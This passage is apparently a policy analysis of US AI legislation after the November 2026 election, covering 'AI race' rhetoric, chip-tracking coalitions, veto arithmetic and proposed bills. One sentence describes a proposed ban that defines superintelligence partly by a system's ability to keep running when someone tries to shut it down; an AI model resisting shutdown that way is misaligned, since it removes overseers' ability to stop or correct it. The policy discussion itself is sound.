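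When Carson opposed H20 sales in 2025, he said that nobody could support them and be "for winning the AI race with China". A year later, David Sacks cited the same race to argue against pre-release approval of models. Both men asked lawmakers to judge a policy by its effect on the American lead in AI. A safety group that defends chip controls only as a way to protect that lead encourages lawmakers to judge its domestic proposals by the same standard, which those proposals may not meet.

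Before the coalition formed, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety.

Talk of an AI race can also be used to support regulation. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the country needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But she spoke days after news of the Hugging Face attack, which gave her an example unrelated to China. Safety groups can now cite real accidents when they urge China hawks to take accident risk into account.

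The alliance also makes chip rules look like a cover for other goals. In 2025 Nvidia unfairly dismissed the diffusion rule, which had ordinary national-security aims, as "doomer science fiction", but some supporters of chip tracking do openly hope to use it for an AI treaty. If Huizenga's clause about chips in the United States was a response to such suspicions, the alliance won votes for tracking chips abroad partly by promising not to track them at home, so its members are badly placed to ask for domestic tracking later.

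### After the November 2026 election

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January, they can decide which bills get hearings. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, wants his bill to pass before the current Congress ends and says he would reject a law that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat.

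These majorities are too small to pass a law over Trump's objection. With every member voting, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators even to overcome a filibuster. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. Chip controls have a vehicle in the defence bill, which presidents rarely refuse to sign, but no domestic bill had a comparable one by the start of December.

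Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. More states may now copy the California, New York and Illinois laws. That would make companies more eager for a single federal standard and Democrats less willing to accept limits on state laws in exchange for one.

The strictest new proposals don't use a compute threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as speed up AI research, break into secured systems or keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would instead let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Courts can decide liability after a model has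 acted, so they don't need an estimate of its training compute. But a pause has to begin before anyone can test the model, and a definition based on abilities gives officials no simple way to tell which training runs to stop.
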